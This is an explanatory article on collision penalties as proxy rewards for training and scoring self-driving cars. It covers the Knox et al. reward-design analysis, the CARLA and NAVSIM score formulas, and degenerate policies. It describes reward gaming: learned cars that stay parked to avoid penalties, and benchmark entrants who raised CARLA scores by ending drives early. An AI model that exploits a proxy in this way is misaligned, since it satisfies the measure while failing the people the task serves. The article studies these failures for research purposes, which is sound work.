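# Accident penalties as a proxy for good driving, and what they leave out

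## What is a proxy reward, and what is it standing in for when the task is driving?

A proxy reward is a score that engineers use to train a machine because they cannot directly score what they want from it. For a self-driving car, the goal is good driving, and the proxy usually includes a collision penalty, which lowers the score when the car hits something. Companies and regulators also judge finished systems by their collisions. Collisions are easy to detect and everyone agrees that they are bad, but counting them measures only part of what people mean by good driving.

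Suppose two cars drive the same five kilometres of a city at the same hour. The first driver slows where parked vans hide the pavement, stays behind a cyclist until there is room to pass, and stops for a red light. The second reads messages on a phone, runs the red light, and passes so close that the cyclist swerves. Nobody is crossing at the time, the cyclist doesn't fall, and both cars arrive undamaged. If a program subtracts 100 points per collision and counts nothing else, both drives score zero. If it also subtracts a point for every minute on the road, the second drive scores higher because it took less time.

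Most people would not accept that ranking. In the UK Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), drivers at a workshop in Leicester agreed that arriving without incident does not make a driver careful and competent if they broke rules on the way.

### Policies, drives and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the car observes to what it does, usually by giving each possible action a probability. A *trajectory* is one complete drive, from start to finish, as a sequence of situations and actions: s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. A *reward function* R gives a number to each step of the drive, and the *return* is the total. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the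 return of a trajectory τ as

G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

with one term for every step until the drive ends.

Traffic varies from day to day, so one policy produces many different drives. Engineers therefore train the policy to maximize the expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)], which is the average return over all the drives τ that a policy π might produce. They can't observe this average, but they can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns.

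Averaging the reward over many drives partly solves the problem with the two drives, because a policy that always drove like the phone-reader would eventually hit someone, and its average would fall. But if it crashes once in 1,000 drives, a 100-point penalty lowers its average by only a tenth of a point per drive. If each minute saved is worth one point, finishing each drive six seconds sooner makes up for that loss.

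Many versions of the formula also contain a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to rewards further in the future. If a car makes ten decisions a second and γ is 0.99, the penalty for a crash one minute ahead counts for about 0.2 percent of its full value. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their definition of the driving task and treat it as an aid to learning.

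Training is a loop that, for driving, runs mostly in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody. At first the policy is close to random and the simulated car soon leaves the road. The program records each situation, action and reward, and estimates which actions led to higher returns. It then adjusts the numbers inside the policy, typically a neural network, to make those actions more probable, and drives again. After enough rounds the car brakes behind stationary traffic, because drives in which it braked earned more reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with imitation learning, in which the program copies experts' recorded decisions. The main attraction of trial and error is that it can find ways of driving that no expert demonstrated, but it needs a great deal of simulated experience and a simulator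 that resembles the road. The designer's idea of good driving enters the loop only through the reward function, so anything left out of the reward has no direct influence on what the car learns.

### The true objective

The *true objective* is what the people affected by the driving want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that engineers use in its place. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses self-driving cars as an example of a task whose true objective nobody can write down perfectly, because arrival time, comfort and traffic law all matter, many of the considerations are hard to measure, and somebody has to weigh them against each other.

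They also propose a test for whether a reward is a proxy. A candidate reward is a proxy with respect to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, if it is positively correlated with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under that policy, each counted as often as it occurs. In their traffic simulation, the true objective is a short total commute for all vehicles and the proxy is average speed. Average speed is a reasonable choice because, under normal human driving, higher speeds go with better-flowing traffic.

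A collision penalty plausibly passes this test when the base policy is human driving. Human drivers who commit traffic infractions tend to have more crashes later, according to Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018) in the RAND Corporation report *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety*. So among people, a clean crash record goes with at least one other part of good driving, obeying traffic laws. But the same researchers caution that the relationship might not carry over to automated systems, and the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues shows why. A correlation measured on human driving may not hold in situations that human drivers rarely or never get into, and a policy that learns by trial and error may spend much of its time in those situations.

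### What people want from a drive

The fullest list of what belongs in the true objective comes from Knox and colleagues, four of whose five authors worked for Bosch, the German car-parts maker. They name eight attributes:

- progress towards the destination
- time spent driving
- collisions
- obedience to the law
- fuel consumption
- wear on the vehicle
- the passenger's experience
- effects on the world outside the vehicle

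The last entry is by far the broadest. It covers people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, and the public body that builds and maintains the road, as well as pollution and the climate.

A designer who wanted to reward all of this would have to express each attribute as a quantity and then combine the quantities into a single number. A bare collision penalty covers one of the eight attributes. The other seven are omitted, so the car's performance on them doesn't affect the score. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward for progress that omits the passenger's experience. It doesn't discourage violent acceleration, so the car may well learn to accelerate violently. Familiar public measures omit nearly as much. Miles per collision covers two of the eight attributes, distance travelled and the number of collisions.

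Researchers who write reward functions usually include more than collisions. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts the objectives in published work into safety, comfort, progress and compliance with traffic rules. It has no separate category for fuel, wear, or effects on other people short of endangering them. The review also finds that the categories are often badly formulated and lack a standard form, and that the objectives partly conflict.

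The people affected by a car's driving have conflicting interests. A taxi company pays for the fuel and tyres, and loses money when a car sits in traffic. The passenger feels the braking. A child on the pavement gains nothing from a quick journey but bears part of its risk. Knox and colleagues add manufacturers, regulators, research funders, residents and society at large, and point out that the right weights would differ between vehicles, and even for the same car when it moves to a region with other driving habits. Ideally, there would be many reward functions, or a single one that took the context as an input. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure whether a reward function matches the interests of the people it affects, and found none.

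Views diverged in the six British workshops, whose 84 participants were split between drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, the small city of Stirling and rural Norfolk. Rural participants talked about speed, poor visibility and the state of the road, while urban ones talked more about pedestrians and other road users. Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. The Department for Transport did not design the study to represent the country, so the proportions mean little. Still, one would expect this disagreement, because people who walk or take the bus see at first hand how driving affects other people.

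### Roadmanship and Drivership

Good driving can also be defined by what a driver does, rather than by a list of attributes. The RAND researchers proposed an influential definition of this kind in 2018, after Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND for a framework for measuring safety. They defined *roadmanship* as the ability to drive safely without creating hazards and to respond well to the hazards that others create. It doesn't depend on legality, so a driver who crosses an unbroken white line to avoid a crash may be showing good roadmanship. The driver reading a phone in the second drive showed poor roadmanship by creating a hazard, and arrived unharmed partly because the cyclist responded well to it.

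Fraade-Blanar and colleagues wanted a measure of roadmanship that would distinguish drivers who create a dangerous situation from those who respond to it, so that nobody is penalized for swerving to avoid danger. They also wanted it to reward predictability and reflect both the official and unofficial rules of the road. They had no such measure ready and noted that nobody had formally defined roadmanship. There had been little need to do so for human drivers, because there were enough crashes to count. They treat hard braking and other aspects of driving as proxies for crashes, which are their outcome of interest. It is also legitimate to treat crashes as a proxy for bad driving, as this report does.

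Laura Fraade-Blanar, first author on the RAND report, later moved to the robotaxi company Waymo and widened the idea. In *Being good (at driving)*, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) call the wider version *Drivership*. Its core is still safety-centric behaviour, which directly affects the chance of an injury. They add socially aware behaviour, which has no clear safety stakes, such as not cutting in where local drivers would find it rude.

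Drivership requires safety but not courtesy, so no amount of courtesy can make up for unsafe driving. In a reward function that simply adds up weighted attributes, enough courtesy could in principle offset a crash. It is somewhat unclear how much courtesy counts, since the authors allow elsewhere in the paper that driving may be improper even when it puts nobody at risk.

Drivership is a standard for behaviour that deliberately leaves out outcomes, because outcomes also depend on the road, the other people present and how near an ambulance is. The paper on drivership opens with the death of Henry Bliss, whom a car struck in New York in September 1899 as he stepped down from a streetcar. The car was passing unusually close because a parked truck had narrowed the gap. The city had no traffic code until 1903, and the driver broke no traffic law. Perhaps the driver should have foreseen that passengers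 would get off, and slowed down. Knowing whether a collision occurred is not enough to judge how well either this driver or the phone-reader drove.

The standard itself rests on what road users may expect of each other. Here the authors borrow a distinction from Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms, and add a third category of their own. They illustrate all three with a minor collision on a freeway:

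- An *empirical expectation* is a belief about what people will do, drawn from experience. One may expect the other driver to leave without stopping.
- A *normative expectation* is a belief about what people ought to do. Both drivers ought to pull over onto the shoulder.
- A *furtherance expectation* is a belief about what people could do to improve the road system. If the cars still run and there is an exit nearby, both drivers could leave the freeway before they stop, which reduces congestion and the risk of a second crash.

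The categories can overlap. Waymo's blog post *Introducing Drivership* gives the example of drunk driving. People expect that some drivers will be drunk, and they think all drivers ought to be sober. Because sobriety would save lives, the normative expectation is also a furtherance expectation.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues tie good driving to normative expectations that society broadly shares and that a driver can physically meet. For example, the average car in 2021 needed 132 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour. A 75-foot limit would be impossible to meet, a 125-foot limit is feasible, and a 175-foot limit would require less than people have a right to expect. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues concede that there is no prevailing norm on hands-free phone calls at the wheel, so Drivership can't be used to judge them.

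Four of the paper's seven primary authors worked at Waymo, and the other three at American universities. Waymo's cars are among those that such a standard would judge, which is a reason to be careful about adopting the company's version of it, though the authors say openly that good driving has no objective definition. The earlier definitions they collected range from smoothness and courtesy to assertiveness, and in one study people described a good driver by describing their own driving.

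Governments have the same difficulty. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government then asked the public and the industry what those words mean, and reported in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) that no clear definition had emerged. Respondents mostly listed behaviours, which officials grouped into vehicle control, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. The consultation also quotes a draft United Nations regulation that sets nearly the same standard, a "competent and careful human driver". The UN adopted the regulation a week later, on 24 June 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

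## Why is avoiding collisions the usual measure of driving?

Officials and researchers have struggled to define a careful and competent driver, but a collision is easy to define. In a simulator, it happens when the car's outline overlaps that of something else. The program can check for this at every step with very little computation, and nobody has to watch the drive and judge it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards that follow fixed rules like this as quick to compute, easy to reproduce and widely used on standard benchmarks.

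Collisions are also more serious than most other things that go wrong on a drive. A rough stop annoys a passenger for a minute, while a crash can kill. People who argue about hands-free phone calls still agree that drivers shouldn't hit pedestrians, and designers can use such agreement to check a reward function. In one test that Knox and colleagues propose, if people agree that one drive is better than another, the better drive should have the higher return. People would disagree about many pairs of drives, but they would agree that arriving is better than hitting a wall, so designers can start with collisions.

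A collision count also works for any driver, human or machine. Displacement error, a common alternative in research, is less fair. It measures how far a planned path lies from the path a human driver took in a recording. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of the same name, points out that a planner loses points for departing from the human's path even if its own path is just as safe. The measure can also be too lenient. In nuScenes, a popular set of recordings, about 75 percent of the scenes involve trivial straight driving. A network that received only the car's own motion, with no camera images, matched the best displacement errors of its time. On a real street it would hit any pedestrian in its way because it could not see them, and a collision check would register that.

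### Rewarding outcomes instead of methods

In their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig argue more generally that designers should measure what they want to achieve in the environment, not how they think the machine should behave. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give nearly the same advice in theirs on reinforcement learning. Knox and colleagues, who quote both books, shorten it to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

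Avoiding collisions is the usual measure because a rule about how to drive is only a guess about what leads to good outcomes. The rule may be right in most situations, but the car will also follow it where it is wrong, because it earns reward for doing so. Knox and colleagues give the example of a penalty for changing lanes. This probably makes for calmer driving on an empty motorway, but it also discourages the car from moving over when a pedestrian or another driver behaves unpredictably. With a collision penalty, the car can brake, steer away or approach more slowly, and it can learn in training which works best.

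*Reward shaping* means giving a program extra reward for behaviour that its designer believes will lead to good outcomes. It is tempting because crashes and arrivals are rare, so they give the program little to learn from. A small reward at every step for staying near the middle of the lane provides much more frequent feedback. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers they examined, and arguably in two more. They warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the program can reach, and that the designer may notice only the faster learning.

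To supply the same knowledge more safely, Sutton and Barto recommend building it into the initial policy or the program's initial estimates of future reward, where later experience can correct it. Some forms of shaping are also safer, because the extra reward is mathematically guaranteed not to change which policies are best.

The textbook advice and Drivership, which judges behaviour rather than outcomes, suit different jobs, although they seem to conflict. Someone judging a single drive has to allow for luck, but training averages over so many drives that luck largely evens out. Training on outcomes works only if the simulator includes the people a careless car would hit.

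The advice also doesn't single out collisions, since arriving on time, an unhurt passenger and an undisturbed cyclist are outcomes too. It gives a good reason to penalize collisions instead of setting rules about steering, but it doesn't justify leaving out the other outcomes.

### Learned and hand-written rewards

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example of a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. A driver has to trade off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and the kerb, and perhaps a mild preference for one lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could confidently write down the right weight for each of these factors.

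"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed learning the reward from demonstrations, assuming that it was a weighted sum of features such as the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. The algorithm looked for a policy whose average features matched the demonstrator's. In a simple highway simulator, it learned each of several driving styles from about two minutes of demonstration. One of these styles was to hit as many cars as possible, so a reward learned this way discourages collisions only to the extent that the demonstrator avoids them.

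Hand-written rewards remained common all the same, and most of them contain a collision penalty. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, examined about 100 papers that use CARLA, a free simulator of streets and traffic. Their lists of the papers that use each reward term give these totals:

| Reward term | Papers |
|---|---|
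| Collisions | 72 |
| Keeping to a desired speed | 59 |
| Distance from the lane centre or planned path | 38 |
| Pointing in the direction of the lane | 31 |
| Reaching the goal | 26 |
| Large or abrupt steering | 21 |
| Breaking traffic rules | 7 |
| Jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) | 4 |

Penalties for hitting something are about ten times as common as penalties for offences such as running a red light. But the collision penalty is usually combined with other reward terms. Several of the common ones, such as the reward for pointing along the lane, go against the textbook advice because they reward a method.

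### Forms of the collision penalty

The simplest version is a fixed penalty. The reward for a step is

r = −x if there is a collision, and 0 otherwise,

where x is a positive number that the designer picks. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* objects that this treats a bump in a car park like a high-speed collision with a pedestrian. Some designers therefore set a different x for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects. Others calculate the damage, which is feasible in a simulator but extremely difficult on a real road.

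Another version makes the penalty grow with the speed of impact:

r = −x(v² + 0.5)

Here v is the car's own speed when it hits something. If x is 1 and speed is in metres per second, the penalty for a collision at 2 metres per second is 4.5 points. At 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour), it is 196.5 points, roughly 44 times as much. Squaring the speed makes sense because a moving car's energy also grows with the square of its speed. But the formula leaves out the other vehicle's speed, so a car that creeps out in front of a fast lorry and is hit gets a very small penalty.

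Designers can also end the drive when the car crashes. Delavari and colleagues list 58 papers that do so, and 11 of these don't appear in their list of papers with a collision penalty. Ending the drive punishes the car if it would have kept earning reward. A car that earns a point per second and crashes with a minute left misses out on 60 points. But if the designer subtracts points for time, so that the rest of the drive would have brought negative reward, the car ends up with more points by crashing unless there is a separate penalty.

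In all these versions the designer has to choose a number, and its effect depends on every other number in the reward.

### CARLA's driving score

Benchmarks have to combine collisions with other things too, and their formulas are public. CARLA's developers run a leaderboard on which research systems drive set routes through simulated towns. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the driving score for a route as

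driving score = R × P, where P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

R is the percentage of the route that the car completes, nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type. The final score is the average over all routes. The current coefficients are:

| Infraction | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.0 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.7 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.6 |
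| Running a red light | 0.4 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.4 |
| Staying stuck in a scenario for four minutes | 0.4 |
| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | up to 0.4 per quarter of the route |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 |

Distance that the car covers off the road earns nothing.

Under CARLA's scoring, the driver who reads messages, runs a red light and passes too close to a cyclist gets 100 / (1 + 0.4) = 71.4 if he finishes the route, while the careful driver gets 100. If he also hits another vehicle, his score falls to 100 / (1 + 0.4 + 0.7) = 47.6. Without the collision, a penalty for collisions alone would rate the two drivers equally. CARLA's score separates them only because of the red light, since it has no coefficient for passing too close, braking hard or exceeding the speed limit.

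The coefficients also produce at least one ranking that most people would reject. A car that hits a pedestrian and commits no other infraction scores 100 / 2 = 50, which is higher than the 100 / 2.2 = 45.5 for a car that runs three red lights and hits nobody.

The formula dates from March 2025. Before that, each infraction multiplied the score by another factor below one, so the score shrank exponentially. CARLA changed the formula after entrants found that they could score higher by ending a drive early than by finishing the route.

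Suppose a car hits one vehicle in every fifth of the route, and each collision multiplies its score by 0.6. It has 20 × 0.6 = 12 points after one fifth, 40 × 0.6² = 14.4 after two fifths, and 100 × 0.6⁵ = 7.8 if it completes the route, so it scores highest by stopping after two fifths. Under the current formula, with a coefficient of 0.7, the same car has 11.8 points after one fifth, 16.7 after two fifths and 22.2 at the end.

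CARLA describes the new penalty as linear, but it is a reciprocal, so each further infraction takes off fewer points than the one before. Hitting one pedestrian takes off 50 points, and hitting a second takes off about 17 more. Stopping early can still earn a higher score than going on if the danger lies near the end of the route. A car that has driven 90 percent of a route cleanly, and would certainly hit a pedestrian in the rest, gets 90 for stopping and 50 for going on, which few people would object to.

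### NAVSIM's PDM score

NAVSIM uses recordings of real streets. For each scene, the system under test receives camera and other sensor data and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along the plan while everyone else repeats the movements in the recording. The score takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, or PDM, a rule-based planner that used the same formula to choose between possible paths. As *NAVSIM* defines it,

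PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1:

- NC (*no at-fault collisions*) is 0 if the car hits a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- DAC (*drivable area compliance*) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
- EP (*ego progress*) is the car's progress as a share of what a reference planner could safely achieve.
- TTC (*time to collision*) is 0 if the car would soon hit something by holding its speed and direction.
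- C (*comfort*) is 0 if acceleration or jerk exceeds a set limit.

NC ignores some collisions, such as those that happen while the car is standing still. This is fair because the other vehicles in the recording can't brake for the car.

Suppose a car hits nothing, stays on the road and keeps a safe margin, but makes only 80 percent of the possible progress and brakes too sharply. Its score is (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 12 = 0.75. If it also clips a bollard, its score is halved, and if it hits a cyclist, its score is zero. Comfort accounts for a sixth of the weighted average. The designers took the weights from earlier work and found that equal weights would have left the top three entries in their 2024 competition in the same order.

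A car that hits a road user scores zero for that scene, however much progress it makes. But the published score is an average over thousands of scenes, so higher scores in other scenes can make up for a crash. A system that hits someone in one scene out of 100 and scores 95 in the rest averages 94.05, which beats a system that never hits anybody and scores 94 in every scene.

Avoiding a collision for four seconds is usually easy. On unselected recordings, a car that held its speed and direction scored 79, while the human drivers scored 91. The designers therefore removed scenes in which the car scored above 80 with this strategy or the human scored below 80. In the remaining scenes, the car scored 22 and the humans scored 95.

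### The extended score

The second version of NAVSIM counts more of what people want from a drive. NAVSIM's *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)* gives the formula, which in its simplest form is

extended score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC) / 16

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) defines the new terms. DDC (*driving direction compliance*) falls to 0.5 if the car travels at least two metres against oncoming traffic within a second, and to 0 at six metres. TLC (*traffic light compliance*) is 0 if any corner of the car enters a junction on red. LK (*lane keeping*) is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the lane's centreline for over two seconds. C now also covers the transition from the car's earlier motion to the new plan, and EC (*extended comfort*) is 0 if successive plans differ too much.

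If the car from the earlier example passes both new checks in the average, its score is (4 + 5 + 2 + 0 + 2) / 16 = 0.81. Running a red light would reduce this to zero. The same offence takes 29 points off an otherwise perfect CARLA route, so NAVSIM's penalty is much heavier, although it applies to only one short scene.

NAVSIM also doesn't penalize a car for failing a check that the human driver in the recording failed. In one scene that Cao and colleagues describe, a truck hid a traffic light that the data wrongly listed as red, so the human appeared to have run it. Drivers may also break a rule for a good reason, as when they briefly enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle.

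For its harder tests, NAVSIM adds follow-up scenes that start near where the car's first plan would have taken it. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) gives the combined score as the first scene's score multiplied by a weighted average of the follow-up scores, with more weight on follow-ups that start closer to the car's actual endpoint. Cao and colleagues found that this combined score closely tracks scores from a full simulation (R² = 0.8). That is good evidence that the shortcut can replace the full simulation, but weaker evidence that the score measures good driving, because both use similar criteria.

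Scores like these are also less comparable than a plain count of collisions. *DriveFuture* (2026), for instance, lists results from before and after a correction to the human exemption under separate names. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse problem. With one combination of software libraries, a planner that drove straight ahead and received no information about other road users scored 79.6 over 12,146 scenes, while a replay of the human drivers scored 74.0.

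The cause was a numerical fault that threw the simulated cars kilometres off their planned paths. The human replays were affected too and failed the checks for leaving the road, so NAVSIM excused the blind planner from nearly all of those checks. The blind planner had fewer than half as many at-fault collisions as the humans, presumably because there was little to hit so far from the road. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the humans scored 88.9 and the blind planner 13.3. The fault was in the software, not in the idea of counting collisions, but the collision count alone would not have exposed it.

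These formulas are now used to train driving models as well as to score them. According to Yang and colleagues, a common way to refine a model is to use the PDM score or its extended version directly as the reward. The weights that NAVSIM's designers chose for ranking entries then also determine how much progress a car will give up for a smoother ride.

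## How large must a collision penalty be, and why can a car satisfy it by staying parked?

A collision penalty on its own has nothing to be weighed against. Suppose the reward subtracts C points for every crash and contains no other term. The expected return of a policy π is then

J(π) = −C × (expected number of crashes per drive)

No policy can score above zero, and a car that stays parked scores zero as long as nobody hits it. A car that drove with no risk of crashing would tie with it, but one with even a slight risk does worse. Raising the crash penalty C from 10 points to 10 million doesn't change the ranking of policies, because C multiplies every score equally.

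### Cars that learned to stand still

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment as a side comparison in *DriveMind*. They tested their own elaborate reward, partly based on a model that compares the scene with written descriptions of good and bad driving, against 14 others in the CARLA simulator. Two of the 14 consisted only of a collision penalty, one paired with the learning algorithm SAC and the other with PPO. Every car had the same network and trained for a million steps. A drive ended if the car crashed, strayed more than three metres from its lane, or stayed below 1 km/h for 90 seconds.

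| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Distance per drive (m) | Route completion | Speed at collision (km/h) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only (SAC) | 0.37 | 4.7 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Collision penalty only (PPO) | 0.43 | 14.8 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Collisions, speed, lane keeping and steering | 21.4 | 664 | 0.29 | 2.07 | 0.08 |
| Full DriveMind reward | 19.4 | 2,083 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

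The cars with only a collision penalty barely moved, and none of them reached a goal. They look much better than the car in the third row, which did drive, if judged only by speed at collision. The lowest collision speed in the comparison, 0.003 km/h, came from another reward under which the car averaged 0.20 km/h and never reached a goal.

Wasif and colleagues also removed parts of their own reward one at a time. Without the part that multiplies scores for speed, lane position, heading and stability, the car averaged 0.58 km/h and again never succeeded. They take this as evidence that the part is a critical safety check. But it also rewarded keeping to a target speed, so a simpler explanation is that removing it took away the main reward for moving.

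A reward made only of safety terms can also produce a car that drives but dawdles. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, trained a system called ZTRS, which looks at camera images and picks one of 16,384 possible four-second paths. The reward was NAVSIM's extended score, without its exemption for human errors. They then repeated the training with some of the terms left out:

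| Terms in the reward | No at-fault collisions | Progress | Consistency between plans | Extended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

"Safety" here covers six terms, including time to collision, traffic lights and lane keeping. Adding a reward for progress raised the progress score by 20.5 points and lowered the collision score by only 0.2. The car rewarded only for safety didn't stop altogether, probably because a safe path earned the same reward whether it was long or short, so the car gained nothing by stopping or hurrying. The car with the best overall score had the worst collision score of the three, although the differences in collision scores are small enough that chance may explain some of them.

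### The freezing robot

A robot that has had no training can also come to a standstill. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot*. It affects planning programs that forecast where nearby people will walk and then search for a path with an acceptably low risk of collision. When the surroundings are complicated enough, the search finds no such path, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

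*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains how this happens when the planner forecasts each person's movements separately. The forecast for the next moment is fairly precise, but uncertainty grows with every further step, so the area where each person might be keeps expanding. In a crowd, these areas merge until they cover all the floor between the robot and its goal.

Trautman argues that better forecasts of where people will walk can't solve the problem, although a lot of earlier research pursued them. Even if the planner knew everyone's path exactly, people walking shoulder to shoulder would leave no gap, and the robot would have to go all the way around them. In one test, a robot trying to get out of people's way like this ran into a wall.

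The planner wrongly treats other people's paths as fixed, when people make room for each other. Trautman's alternative predicts all the paths together, including the robot's, and assigns more probability to combinations in which everyone adjusts course slightly. Trautman tested it in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, in a study of 488 runs. The most complete version did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, at densities close to one person per square metre. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

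The problem also occurs outside dense crowds. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) extends it to milder cases of excessive caution, such as a self-driving car creeping across a junction. The paper cites results from *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, where performance fell by a factor of three at 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, although robots froze completely only at higher densities. It also gives a single example of its own, a doorway wide enough for a robot and a pedestrian to pass at once. A robot that doesn't predict that the pedestrian will move over will dodge unnecessarily.

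The parked car and the frozen robot both stay still, but the causes differ. The parked car has no reason to move, so a designer can fix it by rewarding progress. The frozen robot already has a goal but needs a better model of other people. But a car whose model predicts that others will make room may start pushing in, and it incurs no collision penalty as long as they get out of the way.

### The indifference point

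Once the reward includes progress, the size of the penalty starts to matter. Suppose the car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses C points per crash, and that it covers D kilometres per crash on average. Over N kilometres it crashes N/D times, so its expected return is

N − C × N/D = N(1 − C/D)

A parked car earns zero, so driving beats parking only if D is greater than C, meaning that the car covers more than C kilometres per crash. The crash rate at which driving and parking are worth the same is the *indifference point*.

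Suppose a car earns one point per kilometre and loses C points per crash. If C is 10, a car that crashes every 11 kilometres earns 11 points and loses 10 for each crash, so it does better than a parked car. If C is 1,000,000, a car that crashes every 500,000 kilometres loses a net 500,000 points per crash, so it does best by staying parked. With this simple reward, C should be the number of kilometres per crash below which people would rather the car stayed at home. Human drivers make a similar judgement when they decide not to go out in a snowstorm.

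Most published rewards have more terms than this, and staying parked doesn't always earn zero. Knox and colleagues therefore compare three complete drives: one that arrives, one that goes well until it crashes halfway, and one in which the car never moves. They look for the probability p of arriving at which

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

where G is the return of each drive. There are then p/(1 − p) successful drives for every crash, and the drive that ends in a crash adds another half of the route, so

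kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

One of the rewards tested was for a car making a turn of about 20 metres across a junction. It gave 1 point for getting across, subtracted 10 for a collision, and subtracted 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Arriving after four seconds is therefore worth 0.8 points, crashing halfway −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit −1. Turning and waiting have the same expected score when the probability of a successful turn is 9.1/10.9 = 0.835, or about five successful turns per crash. This indifference point is equivalent to 0.11 kilometres per crash.

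### Nine published rewards

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020, mostly at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely, in most cases by writing to the authors for missing details. Nine of these could go through the test. In the tenth, collisions appeared to be impossible. The estimated returns are:

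| Task and year | Crashes halfway | Parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving in CARLA, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing video game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Turning across a junction, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout in CARLA, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway overtaking, 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
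| Town driving in CARLA, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Town driving from camera images, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

The paper lists the return for crashing in the crowd task as −515.71, which omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The table gives the full value, which matches the paper's final result.

Seven of the nine rewards have no indifference point, because a car that crashed halfway through every drive would still score higher than a parked one. This is usually because the car earns points at every step for speed or distance. Under the 2018 CARLA reward, for instance, a car driving at 60 km/h earned 60 points every tenth of a second and lost 100 for hitting a vehicle, so it could make up the penalty in less than a fifth of a second. The 2017 reward gave 1 point per metre and deducted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage.

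The other two rewards ranked the three drives correctly, but their indifference points were only 0.11 kilometres per crash for the junction reward and 1.02 for the crowd reward. For comparison, Knox and colleagues used American figures for police-reported crashes to estimate the crash rate of a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, multiplying the sober rate for that age by 37. Under the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, driving would still score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

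Knox and colleagues point out that the racing game was never meant to meet road-safety standards. They also had to assume speeds and route lengths where the papers didn't give them, though they expect that other reasonable assumptions would lead to the same conclusions. The comparison with human drivers is also rough, because a simulator may count a light bump that nobody would report to the police, and 20 metres of turning across traffic are far more dangerous than 20 metres of ordinary road. Still, these differences seem unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

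All nine rewards gave the highest return for arriving, so each still favoured arriving over crashing, and the trained cars didn't necessarily crash all the time. The test measures how much risk a car could take and still increase its return when safety conflicts with speed or distance.

### The eight checks

The comparison of drives and the indifference point are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose for any reward function:

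| Check | Warning sign |
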